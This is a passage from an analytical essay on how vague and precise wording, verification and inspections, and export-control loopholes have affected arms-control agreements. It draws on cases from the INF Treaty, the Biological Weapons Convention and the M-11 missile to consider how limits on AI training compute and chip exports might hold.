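The F-16s were hard to reconcile with the firmer half of the promise, the ceiling on quality and quantity. The vaguer half is much harder to break, because a government that "intends" to reduce sales "gradually" can always say that it still intends to. This suits both governments. Beijing keeps a written American promise it can quote and would gain nothing by renouncing it, while Washington would have to reopen the whole question of Taiwan if it disowned the text. The communiqué also has no end date and no body that could rule on a breach.

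The communiqué was useful in 1982, when the dispute over arms might have wrecked a new diplomatic relationship. It probably held sales down for a few years, but the communiqué itself has lasted much longer than that restraint did.

### Two exact limits

The INF Treaty set a precise limit, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729.

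The INF Treaty allowed a government to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to American intelligence, Russia exploited this exception by testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could be fired from a truck and fly a forbidden distance. In January 2019 Russian officers showed journalists what they said was the missile's canister, and said its range was 480 kilometres.

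Russia also argued that American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland broke the ban on ground launchers, because they used a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land version couldn't fire them. It withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and about two weeks later it test-fired a Tomahawk on land from that type of launcher, though not at either site. The treaty's range limit was exact, but the terms around it were still open to dispute.

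The exact range limit also didn't make the main dispute easy to settle, because Moscow wouldn't admit what the missile could do. Washington had another reason to leave, since China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It defined tonnage precisely, as displacement with crew and ammunition aboard but without fuel. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, but all the main navies now built up to the limit because none wanted to meet a 10,000-ton cruiser with a 7,000-ton one.

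Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth, and Italy's Zara class exceeded it by more. In 1936 the Gorizia, a Zara-class ship, had an accident and went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs, where the British could see that she was well over the limit. Iklé's question about what happens after detection applies here too, because the British chose not to act even though the limit was exact and the ship was in their own dock.

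The treaty expired at the end of that year for an unrelated reason. Japan had given notice in 1934 because the ratio explicitly limited it to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, and it would no longer accept that.

The ABM Treaty ended in much the same way. A government can reinterpret a vague limit instead of leaving the agreement, so vague agreements may last longer even if they restrain governments no better. The 1982 communiqué fits that description. The INF Treaty, by contrast, has ended, but it removed an entire class of missiles from two arsenals for about thirty years.

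### Larger samples

Historians can find an example to support nearly any view of vagueness, so it helps to compare many agreements using a consistent measure. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists 29 European agreements or groups of agreements since 1919 and records the current status of each. Ten are in force. They include the 1920 treaty on Svalbard, which vaguely forbids using the islands for "warlike purposes", and the 1936 Montreux Convention, which sets exact tonnages for foreign warships in the Black Sea. Most of the ten concern a particular territory, whereas the INF Treaty and all the naval treaties that limited whole fleets are no longer in force. What an agreement covers may therefore matter more than how precisely it is worded. Lippert also counts the 2008 peace plan for Georgia as in force, although Russian troops remain in the country.

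*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series. Trained coders assessed how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying with each agreement. They rated 81 per cent of the 47 security agreements as somewhat or very precise, compared with 61 per cent of the human rights agreements.

The paper attributes most of this difference to what the parties need from each other. If a superpower treaty said only "reduce ballistic weapons", a state that cut deeply while its rival cut a little would wish it had never signed. But if one country in a child labour agreement protects everybody under 18 and another only those under 15, both still prefer the agreement to nothing. The odds of a more precise text were about six times as high when the parties had to settle on one specific outcome as when they merely disagreed over which version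 they preferred. A limit on AI chips is probably more like the missile case, since each government cares how many the other has.

The paper doesn't test whether precise agreements last longer, and its security sample would be too small to show this, since 19 per cent of 47 agreements is only nine vague ones. It mentions a 2007 study of prisoners of war by James Morrow, who found that when at least one side hadn't ratified the relevant treaty, the clarity of the law affected how far the warring sides reciprocated each other's conduct. When both had ratified it, clarity made no detectable difference.

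Any simple comparison of vague and precise agreements faces the same problem, which is that hard subjects attract vague texts. Suppose wording has no effect at all, and that within ten years 60 per cent of agreements on hard subjects collapse, compared with 20 per cent on easy ones. There are 100 of each. Negotiators use vague wording for 80 of the hard subjects and 20 of the easy ones. Then the share of vague agreements that collapse is

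(0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) / 100 = 52 per cent

and the share of precise ones is

(0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 80) / 100 = 28 per cent

Vague wording would look almost twice as dangerous, even though it did no harm. The bias can also favour vague wording. If governments use vague words for promises they never mean to carry out, nobody will bother to withdraw, and the vague terms will look very durable.

### Wording by accident

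Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided much of this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text on how countries should set up national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that monitor a government's respect for rights. The text came out of a three-day meeting in 1991 that few people expected to produce one. A working group of four drafted it behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The drafters had no time to match soft wording to difficult subjects, and they knew so little about some existing institutions that they left out features common in Latin America.

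Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards, such as the power to investigate and protection against dismissal. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly and nine flexibly, and leave out five. Experts later rated the firmly and flexibly recommended ones as equally hard to introduce, at about 2.5 out of 5. Linos and Pegram then checked which safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had.

Institutions founded after the meeting had a 55 per cent chance of adopting a safeguard that the text left out, and a 74 per cent chance of adopting one that it firmly recommended. They were no more likely to adopt a flexibly recommended safeguard than an omitted one. Authoritarian states responded most strongly to firm wording, adopting 81 per cent of the firmly recommended safeguards and 42 per cent of the omitted ones.

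Flexible wording may even have made the safeguards it recommended less common. In authoritarian states, the chance that an institution had a given flexibly recommended safeguard was 64 per cent if it was founded before the meeting and 44 per cent if it was founded afterwards. In democracies, the chance hardly changed. Linos and Pegram think authoritarian governments put their effort into the firm items, which outsiders could check, and used the flexible wording as an excuse to skip the rest. They treat the result as tentative because it compares different countries.

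The theory predicts something similar in arms control, where a state with hostile neighbours might keep to the firm terms and put less effort into the rest. Suppose an AI agreement capped each military cluster at 100,000 chips and asked both governments to show "appropriate restraint" in cyber operations. By this reasoning, each government would respect the cap, cite it as proof of good faith, and perhaps show less restraint in cyberspace than before.

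This is the best statistical evidence available against flexible wording, but it doesn't bear closely on AI agreements. Linos and Pegram count a provision as flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional, and the Principles mostly use "shall" for firm provisions and "may" for flexible ones. The study is therefore better evidence about optional terms than about vague ones like "heavy". It also measures whether governments copied a design into law, not whether rivals refrained from building weapons. And it can't show what would have happened if the drafters had insisted on firm wording throughout. With governments present, they might not have produced a text at all.

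### Evidence that would settle the question

A better test would compare clauses instead of whole agreements. The two uses of "significantly" in SALT I allow this comparison on a tiny scale. Researchers would take every limit in a large set of arms-control agreements and record how exact it was when the parties signed, how demanding it was, and who could interpret it. According to the same research on the 234 treaties, vague agreements more often refer disputes to an outside body, so if they last, that body may be the reason rather than their vagueness.

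They would also need to record separately whether the clause stayed in force, whether each side kept to it, and how often one side accused the other of breaking it. If vagueness stabilises agreements, vague clauses should end less often than equally demanding precise ones, without being breached more often. If it destabilises them, vague clauses should lead to more accusations, including some against governments that the archives later show had complied. If vagueness mainly serves as leverage, the accepted meaning should shift towards the one preferred by whichever side is stronger or acts first, as it did with the SS-19.

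Some of the data and methods needed to study whether wording affects how long agreements last already exist. Koremenos's *Data Files* offers other researchers the treaty data behind her book. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* shows how to compare lifespans with survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement ends in a given year. It finds that American treaties outlast executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate consent that a treaty requires, and attributes this to the political difficulty of getting that consent. A study of wording would have to separate this effect from the effect of vagueness, since an informal understanding may be both vaguer and easier to drop. It would also have to treat an agreement that expires on schedule, as SALT I did, differently from one that collapses.

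The hardest part of testing this is finding arms-control terms that are vague for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the subject. Translation might supply a few. The English and Russian texts of SALT I are equally authentic, so a word that is looser in one language may reflect an interpreter's choice rather than a political dispute. Researchers would also need to include negotiations that broke down over a definition. If precise drafting often prevents agreement, a sample of signed texts will miss the main disadvantage of precision.

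## Can a limit hold if nobody verifies it?

Inspections cost very little compared with an arms race, yet governments often do without them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises may also see how to attack it. Governments therefore leave some limits unverified and fail to agree on others at all.

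### What else inspectors see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. In a "closed" deal, the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open" deal, the other state also admits inspectors or hands over information. A closed deal can work only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what a state expects to gain from a year of cheating. The secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of producing the weapons that year, and G is how much better off the state would be with them than if the deal simply collapsed. The left side is what the state expects to lose. S is the total benefit of having a deal, which the watching state can offer as a reward and then withdraw, and τ is its chance of noticing a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. (A successful programme gives itself away in the model, because the state wants to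 bargain with its new weapons.)

If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, G is 40, k is 1 and S is 10, cheating brings an expected gain of 6.2, and the deal holds only if spies would notice at least 61 per cent of secret programmes. If the weapons were worth 30 instead of 40, 36 per cent would be enough. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons likewise needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

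Now suppose spies would notice only 30 per cent, and each site that the state opens to inspectors adds 7 percentage points. Opening five sites raises the figure to 65 per cent, which is enough. But suppose the watching state also learns something worth 1 unit in a war from each site, and would rather attack than keep the deal once it had gained more than 3. The other state can then safely open only three sites, which raises the figure to 51 per cent, so no deal is possible. If inspectors could do the same job while learning half as much, the state would give away only 2.5 units by opening five sites, and the deal could go ahead.

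In the early 1980s, during negotiations over the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and radar. The two governments later settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

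Iraq found no such compromise in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, point out that the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had to investigate that office to be sure the programmes had ended, but the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about this. American leaders took his obstruction of the inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he no longer had any.

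The recordings, and similar British cabinet papers from the 1930s, are good evidence that leaders refused inspections for this reason. It's less clear how often the reason was decisive. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they discuss account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of this arming better inspections would have prevented. The United States also wanted Saddam removed from power, and might have invaded even after complete inspections.

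### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

In 2023 two political scientists extended this argument to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They assessed how easily an outsider could tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, judging by its physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. They also assessed how widely armed forces and the economy use it, and how much each additional unit costs. Inspectors who look at a widely used technology are more likely to learn about things other than that technology.

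Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 gave 29 episodes:

| Military use easy to tell apart | Widely used | Episodes | Examples | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Few obstacles |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear material, missiles before 1970 | Some limits, narrow or with intrusive inspections |
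| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost none |

Long-range missiles show how a technology can move between rows. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to tell them apart, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets still stood on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, but on this account the missiles had also become easier to recognise.

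The study predicts that AI will belong in the bottom row, because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside and an inspector who examined the code could learn much that the inspection wasn't meant to reveal. The study suggests that governments limit how states use AI instead of what they possess, even though a victim could then respond only after the harm was done.

I would not treat that prediction as settled, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. The researchers also left out things that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, but a compute limit would cover chips. Only five episodes fall in the bottom row, and the researchers used their own judgment to place each one.

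If a limit covered all large training runs, inspectors would also not need to distinguish military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but their economies needed trucks. A limit on very large training runs would cost the economy less, though the cost would grow as more businesses came to rely on the largest models.

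### The Biological Weapons Convention

The one agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This limit is vague because a country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the convention sets no maximum quantity. The convention also provides for no inspections to verify compliance. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

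The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps as many as 60,000, and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tons of anthrax a year in wartime.

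In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

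The unverified ban failed to restrain the Soviet Union because outsiders couldn't see its programme. The vague wording did little harm, because nobody could have called weapons-grade smallpox peaceful. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, largely because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. The convention therefore required it to give up almost nothing.

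From 1995, negotiators tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, visits and investigations. That July the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would miss a hidden programme while exposing the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This is an especially bad case of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors would have learned a lot about legitimate work without detecting cheating.

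The United States also had secret defensive projects to protect. In September 2001 American journalists revealed some of them, including one in which the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how it worked. The government considered this lawful, but inspectors might have disagreed, and the word "protective" would not have settled the question.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy them. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The governments signed nothing and agreed on no way to check that the others kept their promises.

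A formal treaty would have taken years, and Washington worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. By the middle of 1992 the United States had withdrawn several thousand warheads, and Russia had brought back the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics. These steps, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, may have removed more warheads from the field in less time than any treaty.

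What happened to the Russian warheads afterwards is much less certain. Yeltsin promised, for example, to eliminate half of the nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles. But outsiders didn't know how many there were to begin with, so even an accurate count of what was left would not show whether he had kept his word. Western estimates of the whole short-range stockpile in 1991 ran from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. Most estimates now put it at between 1,000 and 2,000. American officials have complained that Russia kept warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate.

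So the initiatives were probably a success, mostly because both armies had little use for the weapons they gave up. For instance, American nuclear artillery in West Germany could hardly have reached anything beyond Germany once the Soviet army had withdrawn. The initiatives were also easy to reverse. The United States kept its nuclear Tomahawk missiles in storage for about twenty years and could have put them back on submarines.

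### A 150-kiloton limit and a disputed correction

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. Under the treaty, they would exchange data on the geology of their test sites, but only once both had ratified it, which they didn't do until 1990. Both said they would respect the limit in the meantime. The Americans had to estimate Soviet yields from distant seismometers.

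The magnitude of a seismic signal rises with the yield of the explosion, roughly as

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock. The American site in Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits it well. The same explosion therefore looked larger if it happened in Kazakhstan. American analysts had to subtract a correction, and they argued for years about its size. If the correction was too small by 0.15, they would overestimate yields by a factor of

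10^(0.15 / 0.75) = 1.58

and a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 238.

The measurements also had random errors. If there were no bias and 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of two of the true yield, a government that carried out ten tests of exactly 150 kilotons would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one looking larger than 250 kilotons. With the bias as well, the chance would be over 99 per cent. More data can make a false accusation look stronger, because random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, while a bias makes every test look too large.

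From 1984, the Reagan administration reported that some Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the correction for geology was too small. Moscow also accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Officials who disliked test limits had a reason to prefer high estimates, and they could do so honestly because the geology was uncertain.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. They could then compare this yield with the seismic signal to work out the right correction for the site. The results were consistent with Moscow having broadly kept to the limit, and the accusations faded.

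If calibration removes the bias and brings 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of 1.3, the chance that at least one of ten lawful tests looks larger than 250 kilotons falls from 54 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. In 1990 the two governments agreed on routine measurements at each other's sites and finally ratified the treaty, but by then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

The limit lasted through fourteen years of poor verification, probably because either side would have learned little from a 200-kiloton test that it couldn't learn from a 150-kiloton one. Poor verification still caused the false alarms that critics of vague limits worry about, even though this limit was an exact number.

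### Why better verification can leave more doubt

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that American officials in these years were wrong to judge verification systems by whether they would return unambiguous evidence. An inspector with a better system has more reason to trust a suspicious reading. But the inspector also knows that the other side is less likely to have dared to cheat against a better system, and this can outweigh the added trust in the reading.

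Suppose an old system raises an alarm in 60 per cent of years with cheating and 20 per cent of years without. It deters so badly that the rival cheats half the time. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the rival is cheating is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 per cent

A new system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of years with cheating and 10 per cent of years without, and the rival now cheats only one year in twenty. The probability is then

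(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent

The new system is much better because the rival now cheats a tenth as often, but each alarm is less convincing evidence of a violation than it was under the old system.

O'Neill also objected to describing violations as simply "detected" or "not detected", because evidence comes in degrees. A government that treated every alarm as proof would waste the new system, because in this example it would end a deal with an honest rival about one year in ten. The government would do better to ask questions first, for example through a consultative commission.

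### Refusing inspections instead of arming

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show that doubt about what a rival is doing, which has so far appeared only as a drawback, can reduce arming. The ambiguity here is secrecy about weapons, not loose wording. In the model, a big power faces a small one that may be developing advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak.

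Suppose the chances are 30 per cent for a dove, 20 per cent for a hawk and 50 per cent for an opportunist. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked, or 6 if it has the weapons. It loses 0.8 by trying to develop them, and the attempt works half the time.

If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power has a 70 per cent chance of being attacked and an armed one has a 20 per cent chance. Weapons reduce its expected loss from 7 to 1.2, a gain of 5.8. Even an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success is therefore worth 2.9, far more than it costs, so the small power tries to get them.

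If the small power refuses inspections, the opportunist can't tell whether it is armed. Having weapons then doesn't change the chance of an attack and only reduces the damage from one by 4. Trying to get them is worth 2 times the probability of an attack, so the small power tries only if that probability is above 40 per cent. Below that, it can save its money and leave the big power unsure. There must still be some chance that the small power is armed, or the opportunist would have nothing to fear.

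The big power has to decide whether to attack without knowing whether the small power is armed. Some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed, and others leave an unarmed one alone. Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big power gains from the secrecy only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they are very expensive, the small power won't develop them anyway, and the big power may as well inspect. If they are cheap, the small power probably develops them with or without secrecy, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has them.

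Their opening example is Saddam Hussein, who supposedly kept his enemies guessing about weapons he no longer had. They also use Israel as an example, but its secrecy is about weapons that nearly everybody believes exist. Coe and Vaynman dispute the account of Saddam, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports the idea that he was bluffing to deter Iran, and plenty contradicts it.

The model fits a small country facing a superpower better than it fits the United States and China. It could apply to a government that has fallen behind in AI. If that government refuses to let anyone count its chips, its rivals may overestimate its progress, and it may feel less need to catch up. But under MAIM, a rival would then have to guess which data centres to sabotage.

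### When unverified limits have held

Unverified limits seem to hold best when cheating gains little, when each side can monitor the other without its help, and when a government that discovers cheating can quickly drop its own restraint. The interwar limits on battleships largely met these conditions. A battleship in a dockyard was hard to hide from spies and took years to build, so a rival had time to respond. The Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage would go undetected, because they didn't matter much.

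Poor intelligence mattered less for the 1991 withdrawals because cheating would have gained little and the withdrawals were easy to reverse. The biological weapons ban failed to restrain the Soviet government, which saw a large gain from cheating and could hide the work. Detecting a violation is also useful only if a government is willing to act, as Iklé warned. David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, gave a similar warning, according to an essay on New Paradigms Forum. American officials could check China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking fairly well without inspectors, but they still had to decide how to respond to what they saw.

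These are only a few cases, and such conditions are easy to find in hindsight. Still, they give some idea of how an unverified limit on AI training would fare.

### An unverified limit on AI training

The gain from cheating depends on how far a government exceeds the limit. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a training run 10 per cent over the limit gives a lead of about 50 days. A run at twice the limit gives a year, and one at ten times the limit more than three years. Small violations would therefore matter little, like a few hundred extra tons on a battleship. Large ones would matter much more if AI systems began to do most AI research, because a one-year lead could then grow until a rival could never catch up.

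Intelligence agencies observing from outside could estimate how much AI training a country is able to do, but not whether it has broken a limit on training. On the assumptions used earlier, training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the data centre draws about 40 megawatts. Satellites can find a building of that size and its power lines. But the same chips could spend those 100 days answering customers' questions, and a developer could also divide a training run between several sites.

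Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the INF Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as showing what a system might do. This is a bigger problem for limits on dangerous abilities than for limits on computation, which leaves physical traces.

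Training runs are also harder to catch because they can be short. Suppose spies have a 0.3 per cent chance each day of discovering a secret project. They would have a 96 per cent chance of discovering a battleship during three years of construction, but only a 26 per cent chance of discovering a 100-day training run before it finished. After that, its owner can copy and hide the model. For an even chance of catching the run in time, the spies' daily chance of discovery would have to more than double.

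Both governments would keep their chips and engineers, so either could start a large training run within weeks of finding that the other had cheated. But this would also let either cheat quickly, and the honest government would start from behind. Storing the chips out of reach would slow down both the cheater and the response.

Washington would probably find it harder than Beijing to judge compliance without inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to watch from outside, and American companies announce their data centres, publish research and employ people who talk to journalists. A deal that satisfied Beijing might therefore leave Washington unsure whether China was complying. American officials would then want inspections, as they did with Moscow, and Beijing would have more to hide from inspectors than Washington would.

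An unverified limit on individual training runs therefore looks weak. A high limit on the total capacity of a country's data centres looks more likely to hold, because satellite images can show construction and power supply, and a large site takes much longer to build than a model takes to train. This limit would also let a government use its permitted capacity however it liked, including for a single enormous run.

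If a limit needs inspections, governments may not pay for them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) expected states to accept less costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, though it said this could change as the risks became more pressing. More concern about AI would not necessarily make inspections easier to agree on, since a government that expects AI to decide the next war has more reason to inspect its rival's data centres but also more reason to hide its own. Verification also can't create a shared interest in restraint, as an analysis in War on the Rocks of a possible limit on AI chip use points out.

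## Are undefined export limits evaded, and who decides what they meant?

An exporter doesn't need to hide a sale if a limit's wording can be read to allow it. Inspectors could not have settled the argument over China's M-11 missile, for example, because much of it was about what China had promised.

### The M-11

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a political understanding that the G7 governments announced in 1987. Its members promise to refuse, in nearly all cases, to export a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead was thought to weigh about 500 kilograms. The regime has no inspectors or penalties, and each member issues its own licences. China was not a member, but a 1990 American law required sanctions on foreign companies that traded in such missiles or the technology for them.

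Published estimates usually gave the M-11 a range of about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead. Chinese officials maintained that this put it outside the limit. American officials replied that it would fly further with a lighter warhead, and a rough calculation shows how much further. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine takes to burn, the range is about

v² / g

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and the missile's speed when its fuel runs out is

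v = u × ln(weight at launch / weight without fuel)

where u is the speed of the exhaust. Suppose the missile weighs 3,800 kilograms at launch and its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres a second. To carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, it has to reach about 1,660 metres a second, so about 1,950 kilograms of its weight must be fuel. With a 500-kilogram warhead, the same fuel would take it to about 1,880 metres a second, and the range would be about 360 kilometres.

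The limit had exact numbers, but "can carry" was ambiguous. It could describe the missile as China sold it, or the same missile with whatever warhead Pakistan chose to fit.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. That November China told Secretary of State James Baker that it would observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", and it confirmed this in writing early in 1992. Baker said he understood the promise to cover the M-11, but Beijing didn't say so in public. Washington lifted the sanctions in March 1992. American intelligence analysts later concluded that about 30 complete M-11s had reached Pakistan by the end of that year.

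In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions, but only for the transfer of missile parts and technology. Transferring complete missiles would have required much harsher sanctions, and the State Department said for years that it couldn't prove any had arrived. The milder sanctions blocked exports of some American satellites, and the satellite makers lobbied against them.

The United States and China settled their argument over the M-11 missile in October 1994. The United States agreed to lift the sanctions, and China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This wording covered any such missile that could carry 500 kilograms that far, whatever warhead China supplied with it, so it plainly covered the M-11.

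For the rest of the decade, American officials reported no further Chinese exports of complete missiles of this kind. But the promise didn't mention parts, blueprints or machine tools. In 1996 American newspapers reported that Pakistan was building a missile factory near Rawalpindi with Chinese plans and equipment. In November 2000 China made a wider promise, not to help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It defined those missiles by the same two numbers. Within a year the United States had imposed sanctions on another Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. China denied the charge, but it could no longer argue that its promise didn't cover parts.

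China gained most from the vague wording. It sold the missiles, and it twice got sanctions lifted in return for promising not to sell them. The United States also gained something, because each clarification seems to have ended one kind of sale. The clear part of the limit may have worked from the start. China had also planned to sell Syria the M-9 but apparently never delivered any. The M-9 can carry 500 kilograms about 600 kilometres, so the limit covered it on any reading.

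### "For an entity"

The US government itself wrote the vague wording in the more recent dispute over rented computing power. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still buy the chips through subsidiaries elsewhere, so a year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rules. Exporters now needed a licence to send the chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

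The phrase clearly covered a chip shipped to a Chinese company's office in Singapore. But a Malaysian company might buy the chip, keep it in Malaysia and rent out its computing power to a customer in Beijing. The chip would be "for" that customer if the word means "for the use of", but not if it means "delivered to". National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say which meaning applied.

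Companies had good reason to think renting was legal. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In the 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comments on how to deal with Chinese companies that rented computing power to get around the controls, so it probably did not think "for an entity" already covered them.

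### Three years of renting

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia alone had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies. He also described ByteDance as one of Oracle's and Google's largest cloud customers.

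*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. This is a projection, and nobody outside the companies can count rented chips very well. But even if the true share were half that, China would be obtaining a lot of computing power through one undefined phrase.

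Very little of this was evasion in the usual sense. Some exporters did smuggle chips into China, but National Law Review suggests there was little reason to, since they could apparently sell the computing power legally from a neighbouring country.

BIS had chances to settle the question. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and limited how many went to countries such as Malaysia. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a policy statement that BIS issued at the same time. Under that statement, supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" that the models might serve military intelligence or weapons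 of mass destruction. BIS could also put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses.

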